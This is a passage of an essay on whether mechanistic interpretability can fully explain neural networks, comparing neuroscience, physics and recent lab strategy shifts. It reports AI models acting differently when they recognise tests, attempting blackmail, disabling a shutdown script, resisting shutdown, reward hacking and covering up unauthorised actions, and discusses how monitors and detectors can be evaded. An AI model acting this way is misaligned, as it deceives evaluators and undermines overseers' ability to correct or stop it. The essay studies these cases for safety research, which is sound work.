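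The experiment also shows that the methods can fail even when there is something to find. Someone who knew only the results of the neuroscience methods might reasonably have concluded that the chip was too complicated to understand. Jonas and Kording recommend testing methods on systems with known answers before relying on them elsewhere, as interpretability researchers now do with transformers built to follow particular programs. Jonas and Kording also mention the stricter standard of describing a part accurately enough that an artificial replacement works in its place. The hand-written curve detectors were an attempt to meet this standard.

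More data has not solved the problem for brains. *The Future of the Brain, past and present* (Mineault, 2026) reviews a decade of large neuroscience projects and finds that analysis methods are mostly similar to those of 2014, with one conspicuous exception.

Taking things apart has nevertheless worked for some parts of the nervous system. In The Transmitter's *When traditional mechanistic approaches no longer work* (2026), the neuroscientist Bence Ölveczky describes tracing how the retina processes motion and how zebra finches sing. In both cases, he could follow signals from one set of specialised neurons to the next and break a complicated computation into a sequence of simple ones. When he moved on to the cortex, he began to question what it means to understand a brain. Similarly, in InceptionV1, this approach worked for early vision but mostly failed for the later layers.

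### Programs and rules that people know exactly

Olah's other comparison, with reverse engineering the Linux kernel, is awkward for his purpose because people wrote the kernel. They divided it into files and functions that other programmers could work on separately, and much of this organisation survives in the binary. A reverse engineer can be confident that a readable explanation exists because the binary was compiled from readable source code.

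Unlike the kernel and the microprocessor, a neural network isn't built from a readable explanation, so those systems can only show how hard it might be to understand one. The cell is better evidence that a system nobody designed can have a readable explanation. Evolution, like training, keeps what works whether or not anyone can understand it, yet biologists have found parts of cells with functions they can describe.

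Understanding each part of a system may reveal little about how the whole behaves. In the Game of Life, invented by the mathematician John Conway, each square on a grid is either alive or dead. At each step, a live square survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead square comes to life if exactly three are. It is easy to work out what one square will do next, but mathematicians have proved that no general method can determine, for every starting pattern, whether it will eventually die out.

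Larger units help answer some questions about the Game of Life. A "glider" is a pattern of five live squares that moves one square diagonally every four steps. Someone who recognises a glider on an empty grid can say where it will be after a million steps without calculating any of them. If it runs into something else, they may have to apply the rules step by step. Olah hopes to find similar larger structures in networks. Judging by the Game of Life, these could make many predictions easy while leaving others as hard as before.

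SHA-256 is an even less encouraging example. This widely used algorithm turns any file into a 256-bit fingerprint through a published series of simple operations. Changing one bit of the file changes about half the bits of the fingerprint. Each step is easy to explain, but there is no useful description of what makes, say, the 40th bit a 1, apart from the entire calculation. The designers intended this, because a fingerprint that revealed patterns in the file would be less secure.

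Training, by contrast, gives good reason to expect some readable structure in neural networks, and researchers have found some. A network does well by picking up regularities in its data, and people already have concepts for many of these, such as curves, dogs and grammatical number. But some of the computation may still be unreadable, because a network could detect a familiar object partly through thousands of small statistical associations that no one has a name for.

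### Gases and a mechanics of learning

Physicists understand gases in a different way, without following the parts at all. For an ordinary gas,

pressure × volume = number of molecules × a constant × temperature.

If you halve the volume of a gas and keep the temperature the same, the pressure doubles. You can predict this without knowing where any of the molecules are, even though a litre of air contains more than 10²² of them. Their individual differences average out, leaving random fluctuations of around one part in 10¹¹ in a quantity like the pressure.

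*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin et al., 2026) argues that a comparable theory of neural networks, called learning mechanics, is emerging. The theory treats training as a kind of motion, in which the weights move step by step in response to the data. It would mostly describe overall quantities and make predictions that are accurate on average, as theories of gases do.

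They point to simplified networks whose training people can solve exactly, and to simple laws that relate a model's performance to its size and data. Theory has also produced a practical method for choosing the learning rate, which sets how far the weights move at each step. With the usual setup, the best learning rate changes as a network gets wider, but scaling the weights and updates differently keeps it almost constant. Developers can then find the best rate on a small network and use it on a large one, without knowing what any single neuron does.

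These results explain training much better than they explain what a trained model has learned. A law that predicts a model's loss doesn't predict whether the model will lie. Simon and colleagues accept this and say their theory on its own would be too low-level to answer questions about meaning. They see learning mechanics as the physics of deep learning and mechanistic interpretability as its biology. They expect building up to language models to take a long time.

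A physics-like theory of training could still help with the biology-like study of a network's parts. Interpretability researchers generally assume that features correspond to directions, that circuits occupy limited parts of a network, that each circuit matters on only a few inputs, and that complicated computations consist of simpler ones. The theory might show when these assumptions hold. Researchers could then work out whether a network is likely to be nearly decomposable without studying thousands of its neurons.

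### Whether a short description exists

In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) doubt that anything like the gas law describes what a brain or trained network computes. Gas molecules are interchangeable and soon lose any trace of their past, but each brain cell may differ from every other, and its connections may reflect experiences going back to the animal's birth. Averaging over such cells would remove the information that makes the brain work.

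More broadly, Lillicrap and Kording think that a compact description is necessary, at least so far, for what most people would call understanding. Programmers can define a network that learns to recognise objects in fewer than 100 lines of code, and they understand those lines. The trained network also contains millions of weights, and nobody can describe what these do in a comparably short form.

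They use games to illustrate the problem. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules will never lose. No one has found a short set of rules for playing Go perfectly. Books of advice help, but however many rules a player learns, the ones they haven't learned still contain a lot of useful information.

We can put rough numbers on this difference. Suppose a game has a million rules, and each rule is worth half as much as the one before. The first ten rules then provide 99.9% of the total value. If the second rule is instead worth half as much as the first, the third a third as much, and so on, the first 100 rules provide only 36% of the value, and the first 10,000 provide 68%. A researcher who correctly explained the most important mechanisms of a network like the second game would still have much left to explain.

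Lillicrap and Kording expect general intelligence to be more like Go. People know, for example, that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that children and clowns often hold them. No one could derive these facts from a simple principle. A system that knows as much as a person has to store a huge number of such facts, so any description that works as well as the system must also be long. Lillicrap and Kording cite evidence that people had not readily managed to compress networks for recognising ImageNet photographs below about 100,000 parameters, and add that even the compressed versions weren't readable.

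This is a strong argument against a short description of a large language model, but the piece-by-piece proposal doesn't need the description to be short. An encyclopedia is long because the world contains many facts, and people can still read any article they need. Similarly, if a network uses one mechanism to look up thousands of facts, researchers could explain the mechanism once and list the facts. Each part of the description must be readable by itself, and the relevant parts must be easy to find.

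The figure of 100,000 parameters is also less discouraging than Lillicrap and Kording suggest, because it is only twice the size of the curve circuit that Olah's team later rebuilt by hand. But judging by the Alignment Research Center's tiny networks, the most compressed version of a network probably isn't the easiest to read, so the readable version could be much longer.

The length of the description remains a serious problem for Olah's aim of ruling out harmful behaviour, because this requires searching the whole description, not only the part about one topic, such as balloons.

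Lillicrap and Kording suggest that neuroscientists should study how brains learn instead of what they have learned. Simon and colleagues hope a similar approach will work for neural networks. They compare the role of training to that of evolution in biology, where an organ often makes more sense once people know how it evolved. The gradual formation of the modular addition circuit during training is a small example. But knowing how a network learns wouldn't by itself reveal which facts and habits it picked up from a particular dataset.

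### Advantages over neuroscience, and their limits

Lillicrap and Kording grant that a network trained on ImageNet must be far easier to understand than a human brain, because researchers have all the information about it and can run any experiment they like. Neuroscientists can record only some of a brain's activity, and damaging a region may also affect its neighbours. With a network, researchers can record every activation, change a single weight, and undo the change. They can run the same input a million times with different interventions, or retrain the network on different data to see which features still form.

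Simon and colleagues make the same point about training. They think the main obstacle is complexity rather than lack of access, because researchers can measure every weight, activation and update.

However, Jonas and Kording had the same kind of access to their microprocessor. They could observe every transistor, disable any of them and start again. Their chip was also small and deterministic, yet the standard methods did not explain it. Complete access makes better experiments possible, but researchers still have to design them. Tests such as causal scrubbing, rebuilding a circuit by hand and predicting a new mistake go well beyond what Jonas and Kording tried. Most of these tests require a hypothesis about what a part does, and a list of important transistors doesn't provide one.

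Biology has the advantage of a subject that changes slowly. Biologists have had almost two centuries since Schwann to study cells that work much as they did then, whereas AI companies replace their leading models within months. *Mycoplasma genitalium* is hard to experiment on, but Karr and colleagues could take much of their data from other organisms because living things inherited much of their machinery from common ancestors. Interpretability researchers can use data from one network to fill gaps in their knowledge of another only as far as the two learn the same features and circuits.

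## Whether full understanding is worth pursuing

Because models are changing so quickly, researchers have to decide how much of any one model is worth explaining. The interpretability teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic used to have the long-term goal of explaining a whole model. Google DeepMind's team announced in December 2025 that it had dropped that goal, and Anthropic's team moved its priorities away from it a year later. Whether they were right depends on what a full explanation would provide that a partial one can't.

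### What only near-complete understanding could show

Olah hopes to show that a model will never deliberately do some harmful thing because none of its features would contribute to it. He called this aim very ambitious and "kind of crazy", and treats it as a distant goal to guide research.

A partial explanation can't rule out an exception in the part it leaves out, even if its coverage is high. Suppose a model has a feature for sabotaging code that is active on one token in 10 million, and that leaving it out of an explanation raises the loss on that token by 5. The average loss rises by only 0.0000005, so an explanation could match the model's loss to within a millionth and still omit the sabotage feature.

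Even a complete list of features might not be enough. A model could sabotage code without having a feature for sabotage, by combining features it also uses for honest work, such as those representing what reviewers check and where bugs are hard to see. Someone would also have to know which circuits can combine these features, and in what situations.

Partial understanding is much better suited to showing that something is present than that it is absent. One well-tested feature is enough to show that a model represents a concept, whatever the rest of the network does. Researchers can also monitor a model without explaining it. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes probes for an internal signal that accompanies reward hacking (getting the reward for a task by cheating). Probes that catch cheating are useful even if nobody knows how the model computes the signal.

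Neel Nanda, who runs Google DeepMind's interpretability team and was first author of the modular addition work, no longer expects to reverse engineer models fully. In a 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin, he suggested that identifying 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time should help people manage without full understanding, if they use other techniques to fill the gaps.

Suppose a monitor can recognise 90% of a model's concepts and detects each of those 90% of the times the model uses it. It has an 81% chance of detecting a randomly chosen concept on a single use. If the model uses the concept ten times and each detection is independent, the chance of detecting it at least once rises to almost 90%. More uses can't raise the chance above 90%, because the monitor can't recognise the remaining 10% of concepts however often they appear. Such a monitor would be a valuable extra check, but it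 couldn't justify a guarantee that covers every situation.

### Google DeepMind's change of direction

Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* says the team now chooses problems that matter for the safe arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities or better. The team measures progress with "proxy tasks", which researchers can attempt on current models in place of the problems they expect with future ones. In one such task, some researchers train a model to have a hidden goal and others try to discover it.

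One of the cases that persuaded the team came from Anthropic. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misbehaviour unexpectedly fell to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests and behaved well when it recognised one. Anthropic's researchers compared its activations on two prompts, one saying that it was in a test and one saying that it was talking to a real user. They then subtracted the difference while the model ran:

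new activation = activation − *s* × (activation for "test" − activation for "real user")

where *s* sets the strength of the change. With this change, the model misbehaved about 8% of the time. Nothing in the method required an account of how the model recognises tests. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda bluntly dismissed the earlier work on near-complete understanding as useless for this problem.

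The 8% figure is uncertain, though, because the subtracted difference might include concepts related to misbehaviour. If so, removing it could cause the misbehaviour rather than reveal it. Google DeepMind doesn't think this happened here, but considers it important to check. Several other directions also stopped the model from mentioning tests but did not lead it to attempt blackmail in the test scenario. Without knowing what each direction changes, it's hard to tell which one shows how the model would really behave. The method exposed a serious problem with the tests, but a better understanding of the model would have made the result easier to interpret.

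The team's own work on sparse autoencoders was another reason. For the first half of 2024, it mostly tried to reconstruct activations more accurately, without knowing how accurate a reconstruction had to be to be useful. It learned more by trying to use the features. The researchers had predicted that a classifier built from a few readable features would work better on unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false. Autoencoders helped them find things they hadn't thought to look for, such as features that track whether the model can recall facts about a particular person or thing. When they already knew which concept they wanted to find or change, simple probes and steering (adding or subtracting a direction, as with Sonnet) worked better.

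In a third case, Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving a series of maths problems when it learned that it would shut down before finishing. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when told to allow the shutdown. The researchers read its written reasoning and found that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they made clear that allowing the shutdown did, it always complied. They had planned to use more complicated methods if simple ones failed, but didn't need them. Some of OpenAI's coding models still occasionally resisted shutdown after the same clarification, so confusion may not explain the behaviour in every model.

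These cases show that incomplete understanding can solve real problems. But in each case, researchers already knew which behaviour to investigate, or the model wrote down much of the relevant reasoning. Olah's statement is meant to cover behaviour that nobody has seen and that the model doesn't write about.

### Anthropic's change of direction

Jack Lindsey announced a similar change at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026). His team had led the work on Sonnet 4.5. Its old agenda, which was very close to Olah's proposal, was to understand a model fully by dividing it into readable components and describing how they interact. The team now gives more weight to research likely to help with safety immediately or within six to 18 months.

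One reason is that people can rely less on reading what models write. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Lindsey argues that this makes it more urgent to improve and use monitoring that inspects a model's activations directly. This change also weakens one of Google DeepMind's arguments from the year before, because the shutdown case depended on Gemini's written reasoning.

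Another reason is the growing number of incidents to investigate. AI systems have attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take. Developers need to find out why, and the answer often depends on what was happening inside the model when it acted. The team therefore concentrates on detecting misbehaviour that a model doesn't reveal in writing and tracing its causes. It still does basic science, but it now studies how models think and generalise at several levels of abstraction, not only through their smallest components.

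### Turning activations into text

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a tool that turns activations into text, which the company has used when auditing models before release. It involves three copies of the same language model. One copy is the model under study and doesn't change. The second, the verbaliser, receives an activation from it and writes a short description. The third, the reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to recreate the activation:

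activation → description → reconstructed activation

Training rewards the verbaliser and reconstructor when the reconstructed activation is close to the original. The descriptions start out uninformative and improve during training. This is similar to a sparse autoencoder, with a passage of text in place of the list of active features.

Unlike a circuit, a description of an activation doesn't show which weights produced the activation or how later layers use it, so there are no pieces to check separately and join. The description comes from a second language model that is as hard to understand as the first, so nobody can explain it by tracing it back to the pixels or words, as Olah's team did with curves.

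The tool is still useful for finding things. In a test of whether Claude would take destructive actions while writing code, in 16% of cases the descriptions showed signs that Claude recognised the test, although it never wrote this down. The figure was 26% on a standard set of programming problems and less than 1% in real conversations. If the verbaliser produced these signs at random, we would expect similar rates in all three settings.

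But the verbaliser might recognise a test by itself, because the activation contains information about the scenario and the verbaliser is a copy of a model that is good at spotting artificial scenarios. It could then describe a suspicion that the original model never had. Linear probes have the same problem when they compute a property that the layer doesn't represent, and a language model can compute far more than a probe. The right response is to check the explanations with independent methods, as Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) did for their case studies in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*.

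Anthropic also acknowledges that training doesn't explicitly reward descriptions for being readable or true to the model, so a false detail can survive if it helps the reconstructor. Some descriptions include made-up details, such as a quoted phrase about a white jacket that wasn't in the text. People can catch mistakes like this by reading the text, but they can't easily check a claim about the model's reasoning. Anthropic therefore looks for recurring themes rather than relying on single claims. The method also takes a lot of compute, because it writes hundreds of tokens for every activation.

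The Jacobian lens, a tool that uses less compute, reads out concepts with a single linear map at each layer. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, improved it partly by discarding noisy data and filtering out spurious words, so tools that write whole sentences aren't the only ones that make errors.

*The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a forum post criticising the turn away from full understanding, argues that natural language autoencoders fail as explanations because nobody can trace which part of an activation led to a description, and fail as monitors because the verbaliser may invent the thoughts that people are monitoring for. The first complaint seems right, but the second goes too far, because a clue that is often wrong can still be useful if someone checks it. In one test, auditors had to discover the hidden motivation behind a model's odd habits, such as putting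 chocolate in every recipe. Auditors with a natural language autoencoder succeeded 12–15% of the time without seeing the data that had caused the habits, compared with less than 3% for those without one, even when they had other interpretability tools.

### Whether it can be done

Google DeepMind gives several reasons to doubt that anyone will fully explain a large model soon. Sparse autoencoders leave errors that show no sign of going away. Self-repair makes ablation experiments hard to interpret. Models trained to be readable show no sign of becoming efficient enough to compete with leading ones. Models increasingly act over many steps, using tools and reading the results, so explaining how a model computes one token covers only a small part of how it reaches a decision.

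The team suspects that networks contain some readable structure, which determines the main features of their behaviour, and a long tail of messy rules that also matter for performance. It is willing to ignore these rules or limit their possible effect. Limiting them would be enough for Olah's statement if someone could prove that they never lead to X. But when Gross and colleagues tried to prove things about tiny transformers, the parts they couldn't explain made their guarantees much weaker.

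Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, argue that the goal was mistaken from the start. They see no reason to expect an explanation of an AI model to start from its smallest parts, and point out that meteorologists don't predict the weather by following molecules. They also think an explanation people could grasp would have to compress the model too much. A leading model's weights take up terabytes, whereas an explanation that fits in a person's short-term memory would be about a paragraph long, or less than a kilobyte. If a billionfold reduction were possible, they argue, the model itself could probably have been far smaller.

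The objection about length assumes that someone has to grasp the entire explanation at once, but people use encyclopedias without doing so. The point about exceptions is stronger. A short description keeps the general patterns but loses the unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones. However, representation engineering, the approach they prefer, has the same weakness. It finds patterns of activity across many neurons and strengthens or suppresses them, for example to make a model more honest. A pattern that tracks honesty in most situations may not do so in a rare one. Representation engineering is a serious competitor for practical uses of interpretability, but it doesn't bring researchers any closer to Olah's statement.

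Hendrycks and Hiscott also consider the field's record poor. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly matter to a network, hardly changed when researchers replaced some of the network's layers with random values. A neuron in BERT seemed to have a clear meaning on one collection of text and a different one on another. The study of Chinchilla took months and explained only part of one task. These are failures, but saliency maps don't describe mechanisms, and the list leaves out more successful work, such as the accounts of modular addition and copy suppression.

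Defenders often appeal to biology, as Olah does in his comparison with cells. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* argues that neural networks should be easier to understand than living things, which biologists study despite the difficulty, because networks are closed, deterministic systems that people built. Both arguments give a reason to try, but they aren't evidence of success.

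Leo Gao, who led OpenAI's work on weight-sparse models, defends the goal of full understanding in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, while accepting that it might be impossible. A commenter on the essay thinks it is impossible, because no person can hold all the detail of a large model in mind, and because fully answering even one question requires ruling out hidden structure elsewhere that would make the answer wrong. Gao could settle for strong evidence instead of certainty, but the commenter sees little difference between that and the pragmatic approach. The objection to "full" understanding is fair, but explaining nearly all of a model would still be far more than explaining a quarter of it.

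Cammarata has become much more hopeful. If neurons are mostly readable, as he argues, then superposition, one of the main obstacles on Google DeepMind's list, is less of a problem. Researchers can study a network directly and have AI agents run the experiments in bulk. He describes his retrained InceptionV1 as the first non-trivial network he feels he mostly understands. Olah had said in 2020 that nobody understood such a network. Cammarata's statement is a personal impression, and readable neurons don't remove self-repair or make long sequences of actions easier to explain. For Olah's purposes, the small share of neurons that Cammarata doesn't yet understand could also matter more than all the rest.

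### Whether it would arrive in time

People who agree that full understanding is possible may still disagree about whether to work on it now. Google DeepMind wants its research to pay off within about ten years, and it takes seriously the chance that AGI will arrive in two to five years, so it particularly values work that would help by then. It would recommend frequent tests even if AGI were 20 years away, because it expects research with regular feedback to progress faster. It suggests checking after about two weeks whether exploratory work has produced anything useful.

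One commenter on the post objects that this way of planning leads people away from important discoveries. Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world, and might never have developed them if they had considered only plans that would work within a decade. A strict two-week limit might likewise have ended the study of curve detectors, which took months.

Google DeepMind's team concedes that undirected research may produce the biggest breakthroughs, and its members disagree about how much of it to do. The team wants some of the field to continue this research but thinks too many researchers already prefer it. The Sonnet case gives the commenter some support. By Google DeepMind's account, that project began when someone at Anthropic wondered what would happen if they steered the model toward thinking it was in real use, and the practical test came later.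 The case is a good argument for testing ideas before relying on them, but a weaker one for choosing the test in advance.

A supporter of Gao's position suggests calling a line of research promising if it could produce useful results with ten years of effort, perhaps with a lot of help from AI. The disagreement about time therefore depends partly on how soon people can trust AI agents to do much of the work.

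### Whether it would be more useful

Gao compares ordinary experiments on a model to finding a bug in a program by printing a few values at a time. Each experiment gives a little information, and the resulting picture can be confusing or misleading. A debugger, which lets the programmer look directly at the running program, can expose several wrong assumptions at once. Looking directly inside a model would matter most when two explanations predict the same visible behaviour. For example, a model might behave well because it is trustworthy or because it has recognised a test.

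Gao also expects AGI to differ a lot from current models. Developers who understand why a safety method works have a better chance of knowing when it will stop working. Google DeepMind expects the first dangerous systems to be fairly similar to current ones, so it has less reason to worry that its safety methods will stop working.

The two sides also measure progress differently. Gao wants explanations to pass stricter tests, such as causal scrubbing, and reports that every existing method scores zero on the strictest ones. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* proposes working toward a fully readable model about as capable as GPT-1, OpenAI's 2018 language model, and using the lessons from it to attempt GPT-2. Google DeepMind would judge this work by whether it helps with practical tasks. Both kinds of test are worth having, because an explanation can pass a strict test of accuracy without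 being useful, and a method can succeed on a practical task for reasons that won't apply to the next model.

Another commenter on Gao's essay gives what may be the best argument for aiming higher. A detector becomes less reliable when developers use it to decide how to train a model, because they may end up with a model that evades it. Suppose a detector catches 90% of deceptive models, and a company adjusts and retests a deceptive model each time it fails. If the adjustments never remove the deception and each version has an independent 10% chance of passing, the chance that one passes within ten attempts is about 65% (1 − 0.9^10). Someone who understood what caused the deception could try to fix the cause instead.

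The example assumes that finding the cause takes much more understanding than detecting the deception, but nobody has shown how much more. The auditing test is one way to find out. Auditors with natural language autoencoders still failed at least 85% of the time, so researchers who think circuits would help could use the test to show a large improvement.
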